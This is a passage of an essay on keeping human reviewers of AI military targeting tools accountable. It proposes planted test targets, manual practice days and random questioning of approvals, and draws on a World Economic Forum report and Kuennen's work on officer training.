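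Undisclosed tests could show whether a reviewer is really checking targets, which a count of her refusals can't. If an army secretly added 20 targets it knew to be wrong to each reviewer's lists over a month, a careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of wrong targets would refuse about 12 of them. Someone who refuses a tenth of all targets at random would refuse about 2, and someone who approves everything would refuse none. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues more generally that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

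Planted errors would also keep mistakes common enough that reviewers continue to look for them. The army would have to be certain of intercepting every planted target, because otherwise the test could kill someone.

The test's effect on accountability depends on how superiors use the results. If they punish every miss, reviewers will learn to reject more valid targets. If they go through the misses with a reviewer and ask what she would have needed to see, she gets the kind of feedback McGeer thinks people learn from. The results could also raise questions about the superiors' own decisions. Suppose a reviewer catches 4 of the 20 planted errors when she has 20 seconds for each target and 12 when she has five minutes. The difference comes from the time limit, and whoever set it should have to explain it.

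### What officers learn before they command

An officer who has never had to defend a decision is unlikely to ask her subordinates to defend theirs. *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023) argues that the Pentagon has concentrated its training in responsible AI on senior leaders, product managers and developers, and should pay more attention to the officers who will command units using the technology.

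Kuennen describes a workshop in El Paso in November 2022 where cadets, students, philosophers and Air Force personnel discussed an imaginary case in which a target-identification tool had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths. They had to decide who was most responsible. After half an hour, a young officer ended the discussion by answering, "The commander." This is a good answer to the question of who must account for the strike. But the participants probably learned more from the discussion than from the answer, because they had to defend their views to people with quite different training.

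Kuennen recommends open discussions like this one, exercises in which AI systems fail, and regular reminders of the Pentagon's ethical principles, and considers click-through computer courses inadequate. The case for discussion rests partly on classroom research, which found that discussions were most productive when students spoke at length and answered open-ended questions. That is some reason to prefer discussions to computer courses, but Kuennen has no results showing that officers trained this way make better decisions or question each other more. The reminders seem least likely to help, because an operator who sees the same five principles every morning may soon dismiss them without reading them.

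The World Economic Forum adds that workers need regular practice without the system, as pilots need to fly without the autopilot. A targeting staff could spend one day a month building a list by hand. The analysts would have to defend their evidence to the commander, and she would have to tell them why she rejected some of it. This would exercise the judgment that Vallor fears officers will lose, and newcomers would see how people argue about a target. The day would achieve much less if everyone did exercises alone.

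### Finding time to ask

Conversations take time, which armies hope to save by using the software. An officer who approves 100 targets a day can't discuss every one with a superior. Signatures and checklists are attractive because officers can complete them at almost any pace.

She may not need to. Each morning, her superior could pick three of the previous day's approvals at random and ask her about them in front of her colleagues, who could ask questions too. At 15 minutes each, this would take 45 minutes. Because she wouldn't know which three he would pick, she would have some reason to make sure she could explain them all. If she said she had approved one in 20 seconds because 60 more were waiting, he would have to defend the pace or change it.

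With this, officers would again expect to be questioned, and a busy headquarters could probably manage it. It could become a formality if the superior never followed up on a weak answer, and it would need to be tested against written explanations that nobody discusses. Because the questions would come the morning after, they couldn't save anyone already killed by mistake, so the officer would still need enough time to check each target before approving it.
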